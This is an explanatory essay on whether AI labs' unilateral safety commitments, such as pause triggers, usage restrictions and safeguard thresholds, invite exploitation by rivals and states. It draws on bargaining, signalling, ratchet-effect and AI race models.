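# Do Unilateral Safety Commitments Make an AI Lab Exploitable by Competitors and States?

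## The promises labs make and how they could be used against them

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, several of these labs have publicly promised to stop work if it reaches a certain level of danger, to refuse certain uses of their models, or to hold a model back until its protections are ready. Such a promise is a unilateral commitment if one lab makes it and it does not depend on what other labs do. A conditional commitment binds the lab only if others meet a stated condition, such as adopting similar safeguards.

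In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) said it would test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and each time effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is, roughly, the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved.) If a model reached a test's threshold before the matching security measures were in place, the company would stop training. One threshold was a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks that tested whether a model could act autonomously, and Anthropic published the tasks in an appendix. A competitor could therefore learn roughly when Anthropic would stop and what it would have to finish before resuming. A defense ministry negotiating a contract can learn much the same from a lab's list of forbidden uses.

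Exploitation here means that a lab's promise lets a rival or a state gain more at the lab's expense than it would have without the promise. It is hardest to show that the promise caused the extra gain, because labs lose customers and quarrel with governments for many other reasons.

### Three kinds of promise

A pause trigger is a stated condition under which a lab says it will stop training or releasing models. The 2023 RSP is the clearest example. In it, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic promised to train a level 3 model only if its security made theft by criminals and other non-state attackers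 unlikely. It promised to deploy one only after world-class experts had attacked the model's safeguards and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. The company said it would pause if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these standards.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to partners during one. The second promise limited what a rival could take, because a pause would have held up the next model but left the current ones on sale. Anthropic replaced the trigger for a pause with looser terms in February 2026.

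Usage restrictions limit what customers may do with a model, through contract terms or the model's own refusals. They apply from the first day of a contract, whereas a pause trigger may never fire. The best-known case is Anthropic's dealings with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) named two uses that Anthropic would not allow: mass surveillance inside the United States, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei, who runs the company, called domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly because he considered current AI too unreliable for them, and he offered to work with the department on fixing that. So the first restriction looks permanent,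 while the second could lapse as the technology improves, and a negotiator on the other side would presumably notice this.

Labs also set safeguard thresholds, which specify a level of capability and the protections that must exist before a model at that level goes any further. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Safeguard thresholds overlap with pause triggers, since a lab whose safeguards are late has to wait under either one, and the 2023 RSP contained both. They differ mainly in what the lab stresses and in how much discretion the word "sufficiently" gives it. The RSP and the *Preparedness Framework*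 are both frontier safety frameworks, the general name for a lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

### What makes a promise unilateral, public and costly

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described its RSP as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". Anthropic wrote in the policy's 2023 text that even if other companies' language models already posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own to do so. The policy did include an escape clause, wording that lets a lab relax a commitment because of what a less careful rival is doing, but it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

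Few promises are entirely unilateral. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes explicitly conditional promises, such as one to match its competitors' safety if all the leading ones can make strong safety arguments. Other promises are joint. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement is not legally binding, but it falls outside the question because the signatories committed to it together.

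When a lab makes a safety promise public, rivals can plan around it and critics can quote it. Keeping the promise private would prevent this, but then customers, staff and regulators could not rely on it, and a lab cannot publish a promise for them alone.

A promise to do what the lab would have done anyway does not expose it to exploitation. Other promises bring burdens such as delay, extra engineering and lost sales. Some of these burdens are large. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. Others turn out to be bearable. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its RSP, it reported that it had put its level 3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". Rivals can plan around a promised pause, and customers can take comfort from it, only if they believe it will happen,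 so a promise too weak to exploit is probably also too weak to reassure anyone.

### Three routes to exploitation

**Undercutting by rivals.** To keep a safety promise, a lab may delay a release, spend money on safeguards or refuse a class of customers. A competitor without the promise can release sooner, charge less or take the refused business, leaving the lab with less revenue to pay for its next model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, treats safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, and predicts that voluntary commitments will erode as a result. Anthropic similarly says that if one careful developer paused and the rest did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

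This route may be less open than it looks, for two reasons. First, the stopping point is much less exact than the 2023 text suggested. After two and a half years of testing, Anthropic said that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it often could not tell whether they had passed them. A rival can hardly time a product launch by a threshold if the lab itself can't tell when its models have passed it. Second, rivals may not speed up at all. In the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold, but if one lab did keep it, the others would slow down too, from 50 to 35 percent on the paper's measure of speed.

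A state can coerce a lab because it can be the lab's customer, regulator and lawmaker at once. Officials can see from a published restriction exactly what to ask the lab to give up. Amodei lists three threats that followed Anthropic's refusal to drop its two exclusions: removal from the department's systems, use of the Defense Production Act to force the change, and a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that excludes a supplier from defense systems on national security grounds. The department carried out the third threat in March 2026.

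Coercion can also push a lab to make more promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States might credibly limit its own use of powerful AI, raises the worry that the means of making such commitments could help adversaries coerce the country into particular ones. Similarly, once a lab has shown that it can make binding commitments, others may start demanding specific ones.

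**An opponent can hold a lab to its own words** by attacking the gap between what the lab said and what it did, even if the opponent doesn't care whether anyone keeps the promise. One example is the suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, who helped found the company and now owns a competitor, xAI. He alleged that OpenAI had violated its commitment to remain a nonprofit and asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late, so the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

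The same thing happens in public on a smaller scale, and breaches of precise promises are the easiest to spot. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy change log that it once finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months. The delay was trivial and the company had a sensible explanation, but it would have had no breach to report if its promise had been vaguer.

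Competitors can undercut a lab that keeps an expensive commitment. If the lab drops the commitment to avoid this, it can be sued for breaking its promise.

### How to tell whether the promise was to blame

For every case, the questions are what exactly the lab promised, who gained, whether the promise caused the gain, and what happened to comparable labs that had made no such promise.

Most accounts go wrong on the third question, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a lab holds a model back for three months, and a rival's share of business customers rises by six points in that time. If the rival had been gaining a point a month before the pause, it would probably have gained about three of those points anyway, so the pause explains at most the other three. The pause explains even less if another lab, with no promise to keep, also lost customers to the rival in those months, perhaps because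 the rival had cut its prices.

This means distinguishing the cost of keeping a promise from pressure that the promise caused and pressure that would have come regardless, though all three look alike from outside. Amodei's several hundred million dollars is a cost. It is evidence of exploitation only if competitors picked up the business, and his figure covers only what Anthropic lost. The Pentagon dispute involves all three. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, writes that the department had decided in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts within 180 days, so every lab that sold to it was going to face the demand. She adds that it finalized an agreement with OpenAI as it designated Anthropic. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems.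 Anthropic therefore did not cause the demand, but this does not settle whether its promise explains the severity of what followed.

The test is limited because there are only a handful of leading labs, and the ones that make strong promises differ from the others in staff, customers and politics, any of which could explain what happens to them. Labs without promises are also hard to find. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Most comparisons are therefore between stronger and weaker promises, and they can show that an answer is more or less likely, but not that it is certain.

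### Where people disagree

One view is that rivals exploit a lab's promises, or would as soon as those promises began to constrain it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments had stopped making sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A lot depends on whether the nearest rival is both close behind and careless. If it is a year behind, a three-month pause does the leading lab little harm.

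Others hold that promises benefit the labs that make them, by building trust and leading competitors to imitate them. Anthropic called this a "race to the top", and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks by law, which puts some of the same burden on competitors. Some of the imitation would surely have happened without Anthropic, though. By Anthropic's own account in 2023, the testing group ARC Evals was already developing the idea, and the British, European and American governments were working on proposals.

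A more skeptical view is that these promises bind labs too little to matter. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, says that the company could always revise the policy, even if it was easy to get the impression that it was binding itself permanently. Karnofsky is comfortable with that, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is not, and his *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the abandoned commitments as a question of trust. If this view is right, labs are in little danger of exploitation because they will drop a promise before it hurts them much, but the promises also give the public little protection.

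The last view is that a state that presses a lab is taking back a decision that was never the lab's to make, rather than exploiting the lab. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. A federal appeals court sided with the department in September 2026. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorized uses, as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic's Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, but he objects to the company being punished on top of losing the contract. Rosen, who thinks contracts are a poor substitute for proper rules on military AI, agrees that the department could have ended the contract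 or put it out to bid again.

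## Theory of commitment and costly signals

Economists have a standard reason to expect that a public promise will protect the lab that makes it, because others gain little by pressuring a lab that cannot back down. They also have a reason to expect the opposite, because a lab that shows it can bear one burden may soon be given another. Each argument depends on its own assumptions, which do not obviously fit a company that can rewrite its own promises.

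### Giving up options to gain bargaining power

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked why anyone ever concedes when both sides would accept any of a range of deals. His answer was that people concede when they think the other side won't. A bargainer can therefore gain by making himself unable to concede, provided the other side knows it.

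His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet changes his incentives, because a price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all. He is therefore telling the truth when he says he would walk away, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

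For this to work, the seller must see the bet and believe in it, and the buyer must be unable to cancel it. Schelling thought the last condition was harder to meet than it looks. For example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and the bargaining would then be between the seller and the third party.

A lab's published safety policy is easy to see but not irreversible, since the lab can cancel its own promise. The main thing holding the lab to that promise is its reputation. Schelling considered reputation a powerful means of commitment, but only where outsiders can observe both the original position and the final outcome. Anyone can see that a lab has not released a model, but it is much harder for outsiders to see whether a military customer is respecting a usage restriction on a classified network.

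The wording of a commitment also affects how firm it is. Schelling argued that principles make firmer commitments than numbers do, because a negotiator who insists on a wage of $2.07½ has no good argument against an offer of $2.02¼. On this view, a refusal to assist mass surveillance should be easier to defend than a threshold of 50 percent on a set of test tasks. But he also warned that any room for judgment weakens a commitment, since an opponent can argue that a concession would not really break it. Which weapons count as "fully autonomous", for example, is open to dispute, and a lab that wanted to concede might willingly accept an interpretation that allowed it to.

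### Signals that a careless lab would not copy

A promise can also help a lab show customers and regulators what kind of lab it is. Any lab can call itself careful, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that when two kinds of people both want to pass for the better kind, an action can separate them only if it is harder or more expensive for the worse kind. Otherwise both kinds make the same choice, and an observer learns nothing from it.

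In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not get that much education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. The more productive ones will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, even though education does not raise their output.

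The same arithmetic applies to a delayed release. Suppose customers will pay a lab $100 million extra if they believe it is careful. A month's delay costs a careless lab $100 million but a careful lab only $50 million, because the careful lab wanted to spend some of that month on tests anyway. A six-week delay would then distinguish the two labs. A two-week delay would not, because the careless lab would copy it, and a three-month delay would cost even the careful lab more than the extra sales were worth. These figures are invented, but the signal depends on the difference in monthly cost. If delay costs less for whichever lab has more money in the bank, a long delay shows that a lab is rich rather than careful.

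Writing a policy costs every lab about the same, so publication alone does not satisfy Spence's condition. The policy becomes informative when it makes the lab do something that a careless lab would find too expensive.

Honest signaling can also leave the signaler worse off. If 90 percent of Spence's workers were productive and nobody signaled, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.9. With signaling, the productive workers earn 2 but spend at least 0.5 on education, which leaves them at most 1.5. A careful lab in an industry that customers already trust could lose out in the same way, even if no rival or state exploited it.

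### Tying hands and sinking costs

Schelling's buyer makes a commitment that changes his incentives, while Spence's workers send a signal that reveals something about themselves. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that scholars of international relations often confused commitment with signaling until the political scientist James Fearon separated them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can convince another state. The leader can sink costs by paying for something now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties the public imposes later if the leader fails to follow through. For a lab, the audience would include customers and staff as well as voters.

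In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who makes a promise loses nothing if nobody challenges it, but if someone does, backing down is more damaging than it would have been without the promise. Labs face much the same tradeoff when they use a public promise to show resolve.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences the other way gives two more types. The sender incurs installment costs later, whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs now, but can recover some of them by keeping its word. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used all four types to sort signals about AI in *Decoding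 Intentions* (2023).

| Type of cost | When it falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Unilateral policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centers |
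| Reducible | Now | Yes | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret, alternative design principles |

CSET describes a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That fits tied-hands and reducible-cost signals but not sunk-cost signals, because the sender of a sunk-cost signal has already spent the money whether or not it backs down.

The difference matters for exploitation because a frontier safety framework usually mixes several types of signal. A state can't gain by demanding back money that a lab has already spent on security. The continuing expense of running safeguards is an installment cost, which gives a lasting advantage to a rival that spends less. The promise itself ties the lab's hands, and it is the part a state can pressure the lab to abandon, because the lab could still break it.

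A revisable policy binds a lab roughly as long as breaking it would cost the lab more than it would gain. If breaking the policy would cost $300 million in departing staff and lost customers, the lab will accept a delay that costs $200 million but find a reason to revise the policy when the delay would cost $500 million. A requirement to give notice or publish reasons makes revision more embarrassing, which somewhat raises the cost of breaking the promise.

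*Untying Hands* (2022), an experimental study of states in conflict, found that a state can also lower the public cost to its opponent of backing down, through a counterthreat, a reassurance or a moral reframing. The paper describes this as restoring the opponent's freedom to concede. A government might do this to a lab by presenting a concession as a patriotic duty, so that fewer customers and employees would hold it against the company.

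Small penalties may do little. In Quek's experiments, all four types of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. A lab could create a reducible cost by leaving a large deposit with a third party, who would return it only if the lab kept its promise.

### When a threat pays

A simple game shows when a promise might deter a state. Suppose a state wants a lab to drop a usage restriction. If the lab concedes, the state gains 100. If the lab refuses, the state has to carry out its threat and loses 50, because it gives up a useful supplier and has to defend itself in court. If the state makes no demand, it gains nothing. If the lab concedes with probability *p*, the state's expected gain from making the demand is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third.

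A credible promise lowers *p*. If it cuts the state's estimate of the chance that the lab will concede from 60 percent to 20 percent, the value of the demand to the state falls from 40 to minus 20, and a sensible state will not make it.

A promise can leave the lab worse off if it fails to deter the state. Suppose the lab would lose 30 by conceding and 60 if the state punished it for refusing. Without a promise, it concedes. If it has made a promise and would lose another 40 by breaking it, conceding would mean losing 70, so it refuses. When this deters the state, the lab avoids losing 30. When the state punishes it anyway, the lab loses 60, which is 30 more than if it had promised nothing. With these numbers, the promise is worth making only if it deters the state more than half the time. If the state can raise the punishment to 80, the lab will break its promise and lose 70, instead of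 the 30 it would have lost without one.

States can often increase the punishment they threaten by including an unrelated issue. Schelling's example is a negotiation over tariffs on cheese and cars, in which one country threatens a tariff on some other product. The threat fails if the other side's negotiators have no authority to discuss that product. A lab that depends on the same government for contracts, export permission and regulatory approval is exposed to similar threats, and the degree of exposure depends on whether the law keeps those decisions separate.

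A promise the lab makes before any threat can discourage the threat, but once a state has publicly committed itself to punishing a refusal, a new promise from the lab mostly makes conflict certain.

The state may want to carry out its threat, though the analysis so far assumes it would rather not. If punishing one lab persuades other suppliers to accept the state's terms, and this is worth 30 to the state, carrying out the threat is a net loss of only 20. The state should then make the demand whenever the chance of a concession is above one sixth. If persuading the other suppliers is worth more than 50, the state gains whether or not the lab concedes, so even a perfectly credible promise will not deter it.

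Schelling noted that a threatener may follow through to teach a lesson, and that a negotiator with many other deals pending can more convincingly refuse to concede. Both points fit a defense ministry with many suppliers better than most labs. Publicity makes a lab's promise more binding, but it also makes punishing the lab a more effective lesson, because the ministry's other suppliers are watching.

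Even then, it is not clear that the state has exploited the promise. If the example is worth 70, the state gains 20 when the lab refuses, but it would have gained 100 from a lab that had promised nothing and conceded. The promise has left both worse off. The state would gain from the promise only if the example were worth more than 150, or if the state would never have bothered a lab that kept its restrictions quiet.

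### The ratchet effect

The opposing argument comes from the economics of planning and regulation. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who sets production targets without knowing how much a firm can produce. The planner learns from the firm's results and revises the targets. The firm expects this and produces less than it could, to avoid tougher targets later. It holds back because the planner cannot commit to how it will revise the targets.

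Regulated companies face the same incentive. In its *Popular information* on Jean Tirole's work, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) says a low-cost producer that works hard and earns large profits under one contract can expect stricter demands in the next, so it may work less hard. The Academy adds that a regulator who cannot offer long-term contracts should use weaker incentives and learn about the producer's costs gradually.

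Applied to AI, the argument is that a lab that keeps a demanding promise shows officials and large customers how much it can bear. When Anthropic reported that it had implemented its level 3 safeguards at reasonable cost, it gave regulators grounds to ask for more. A lab that expects this has a reason to exaggerate its costs or do less safety work than it could. Resisting threats creates a similar problem. A lab that endures a punishment without giving in shows that it is stubborn, which should discourage the next threat, but also that the punishment was too small.

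The effect of ratcheting depends largely on who does it. If a customer asks one lab for more and more, that lab bears the extra cost alone. But when a legislature requires every lab to adopt the first lab's safeguards, rivals lose the advantage they had from doing without them, and the first lab may be better off than before.

Competition weakens the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found in experiments with employers and workers that workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labor market, but hardly at all when there was. A lab with plenty of other customers can walk away from a buyer who keeps asking for more, but it is much harder to walk away from a government that writes the laws.

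Rising demands are also weaker evidence of a ratchet than they seem. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) used nine annual surveys to study how companies set targets for their managers. Targets rose after good performance, but managers who had done well found their next targets easier to meet, so the study rejected the ratchet hypothesis. The finding was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. Similarly, a safety rule that tightens every year could still be getting easier for labs to follow.

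### Whether the ability to commit invites demands

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, since they might otherwise attack first. In the paper's model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the adversary cannot tell which. If the adversary does not attack, the United States gains an overwhelming advantage and then decides whether to use it.

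Sunk costs do not help here because an aggressive government would incur them too. It would have more reason to, since avoiding an early war gives it the chance to dominate later, and this is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. A careless lab could have a similar incentive if looking careful now would win it the freedom to race ahead later.

Tied hands can work in the model, but only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains that this is difficult to arrange because a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. For a lab, too, the temptation to break a promise grows with the value of the next model, while the loss from annoying customers may stay about the same.

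A commitment may also fail because the people behind it change. In the model, the adversary holds back only if the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive is no higher than the harm from war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the adversary attacks once that chance exceeds 10 percent. A lab's customers have a milder version of the same worry, since a new chief executive or board may not care about an old promise.

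One of the paper's more speculative remedies is escrow. The United States could keep many AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This would be far more binding than a policy statement, but it would also give the host country leverage over the United States.

The paper's argument that commitment devices may invite coercion follows a logic Schelling described in a footnote on the secret ballot. Voters who cannot prove how they voted cannot sell their votes, and nobody can usefully threaten them. Similarly, a state that coerces a lab into a concession gains little lasting benefit if the lab can quietly reverse it later. But if the lab has set up outside auditors and binding procedures to make its safety promises believable, the state can demand that the lab use them to guarantee the concession too.

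*Demonstrating Restraint* treats this as a question for future research and gives no example of it happening. It suggests developing mechanisms that work only for reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty. A lab could similarly give an auditor authority to check only for one forbidden use. The comparison between a lab and a superpower is loose. A lab is much easier to coerce, but it can ask a court to protect it from its own government, while the United States has no such court.

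### What theory cannot settle

The models show what follows if audience costs are high or if a state dislikes carrying out its threats, but not whether either is true of a particular lab or government. Even in international relations, where most of this work began, the models fit the evidence unevenly. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, and he found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to operate in every real case. According to Quek, the evidence on whether costly signals work is mixed.

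A lab can estimate some of the missing numbers more easily than others. Experiments on broken promises show roughly how harshly people punish them, and the lab can ask its own staff and customers how they would react. It will find it much harder to learn how much an official expects to gain by making an example of it, and in the demand game that expected gain can determine whether a promise deters anyone.

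## Models of what rivals do when one lab slows down

A lab that promises more caution has to guess how its competitors will react. In economic terms, safety efforts are strategic substitutes if a rival does less safety work when the lab does more, and strategic complements if the rival also does more.

Suppose labs A and B each put an effort of 0.3 into safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, and A promises to raise its effort to 0.6. B responds by changing its own effort by 0.12, which is 0.4 times A's change. If efforts are substitutes, B cuts back to 0.18 and total effort rises by only 0.18. If they are complements, B goes up to 0.42 and total effort rises by 0.42.

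If every 0.1 of effort costs $10 million, A spends an extra $30 million in both cases. When efforts are substitutes, B saves $12 million, which it can put into its next model, and it also benefits from any protection that A's work gives the whole industry. B gains at A's expense, but the total amount of safety work still rises. B can gain even when efforts are complements. If safety work delays releases, A slows down more than B does, and B may take some of A's customers.

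### When others can lean on your effort

The best-known argument for substitutes comes from research on pollution. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens if one country cuts its emissions by more than its economic interest requires. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Every country benefits from the total cut, but each further ton is worth a little less than the last. Each country pays only for its own cuts, and each further ton costs it more. When one country cuts more, the next ton is worth less to its neighbor, so the neighbor cuts less. But cutting less also makes the neighbor's next ton cheaper to cut, so it offsets only part of the first country's extra effort. The response rate is therefore between 0 and 1, like the 0.4 in the example.

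Hoel also found that if countries go on to negotiate, an earlier unilateral cut can leave total emissions higher than they would otherwise have been. Suppose lab B would have agreed to raise its effort to 0.6 if A did the same, for a total of 1.2. If A has already promised 0.6 unconditionally, it has nothing left to offer, so B settles at 0.18 and the total is 0.78. That is more than the 0.6 they started with, but far less than a deal would have achieved.

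When A does more safety work, B needs less of its own and cuts back, and this would happen even if the two labs never communicated. A also loses bargaining leverage by committing unconditionally, because B would have made concessions in exchange for the commitment. A could avoid that second loss by making its commitment conditional on B's.

Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmentalists to push their own government into unilateral emissions cuts. Brandt replies that if costs are similar everywhere, a country that privately learns they are low can prove it by cutting, and others may follow. Anthropic's report that its level 3 safeguards were affordable could have a similar effect on labs that had expected them to cost much more. But Brandt warns that the country that moves first is probably the one most optimistic about how others will respond, and so the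 most likely to be disappointed.

The comparison with pollution is limited because a lab's safeguards mostly protect people from that lab's own models. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country's cut substitutes for another's. But if lab A's model refuses to help with a biological weapon and lab B's does not, A's extra effort gives B little reason to relax its own safeguards.

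### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

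Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* teams is one time in *n*. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, for a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams would choose 0.2, for an 80 percent chance. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose by lowering its safety.

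If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Adding teams makes the race safer in only one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

When capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. If it were any safer, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The teams in this model make no promises, but the rule shows what a binding one would do. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. Without a promise, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

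If the leader instead binds itself to 0.3, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to about 90 percent. If the leader binds itself to 0.6, the second team can win with just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to about 60 percent. The leader loses the race in both cases. In this setting a weak promise is the worst choice, because it gives up the race and makes the outcome more dangerous. With a lead of 0.6, the leader could promise a safety level of 0.6 and lose nothing, since it would have chosen that level anyway.

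### Promises with punishment

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models 100 developers who race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Developers can make promises and punish those who break them. A developer who skips safety precautions saves money and works faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example), but may lose everything in a disaster.

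At that speed, if skipping precautions carries more than about a 78 percent chance of disaster, taking them is best for each developer and for developers as a group. Below about 33 percent, developers as a group do better by skipping them, although this counts only their own payoffs and not harm to anyone else. Between those figures, developers tend to skip precautions even though they would be better off if everyone took them.

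Before a race, the two developers can make a conditional commitment to be safe, which holds only if both agree to it. If one breaks the commitment, the other can slow the violator down, but doing so also slows itself somewhat. In another version, an outside institution punishes the violator instead, with similar results.

In much of the middle range, the most successful developers promised to be safe, kept that promise with anyone who had also made it, skipped precautions with anyone who had not, and punished anyone who broke it. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the punished developer, some developers survived by promising safety and breaking the promise. Unsafe behavior was less common when the punisher lost only 0.3 times as much speed as the punished developer. The strategy closest to a unilateral commitment, being safe with everyone without promising anything, became dominant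 only when disaster was very likely.

If a lab breaks its word, its rivals have no obvious way to slow it down as punishment. Han and colleagues suggest that punishment could work through the lab's public reputation, but that requires customers or staff who care enough to leave.

### When a catastrophe ruins every lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the most detailed estimate of what one lab's restraint would achieve. In its model, each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time to build up before AI reaches the most dangerous levels.

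In the model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a fixed value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times that amount. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival.

When the labs race, they spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent. They would then finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

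The gap is so wide because a racing lab will delay another month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the risk added up over the whole race) by at least 8.3 percent. Under the common rule, 0.25 percent is enough. Of the 8.3 percentage points, ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

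If one lab adopts the common rule's pace alone, its two rivals slow down to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Under the model's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1 percent and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. The rivals therefore exploit the careful lab on a large scale, even though they have slowed down and everyone is safer.

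A milder promise hurts the lab much less. If the lab cuts its research share to 10 percent, its rivals slow down only to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent. The lab's chance of the prize drops to about 20 percent, but the lower risk almost makes up for this, so its expected payoff barely changes. Its rivals' payoffs still rise by about 40 percent.

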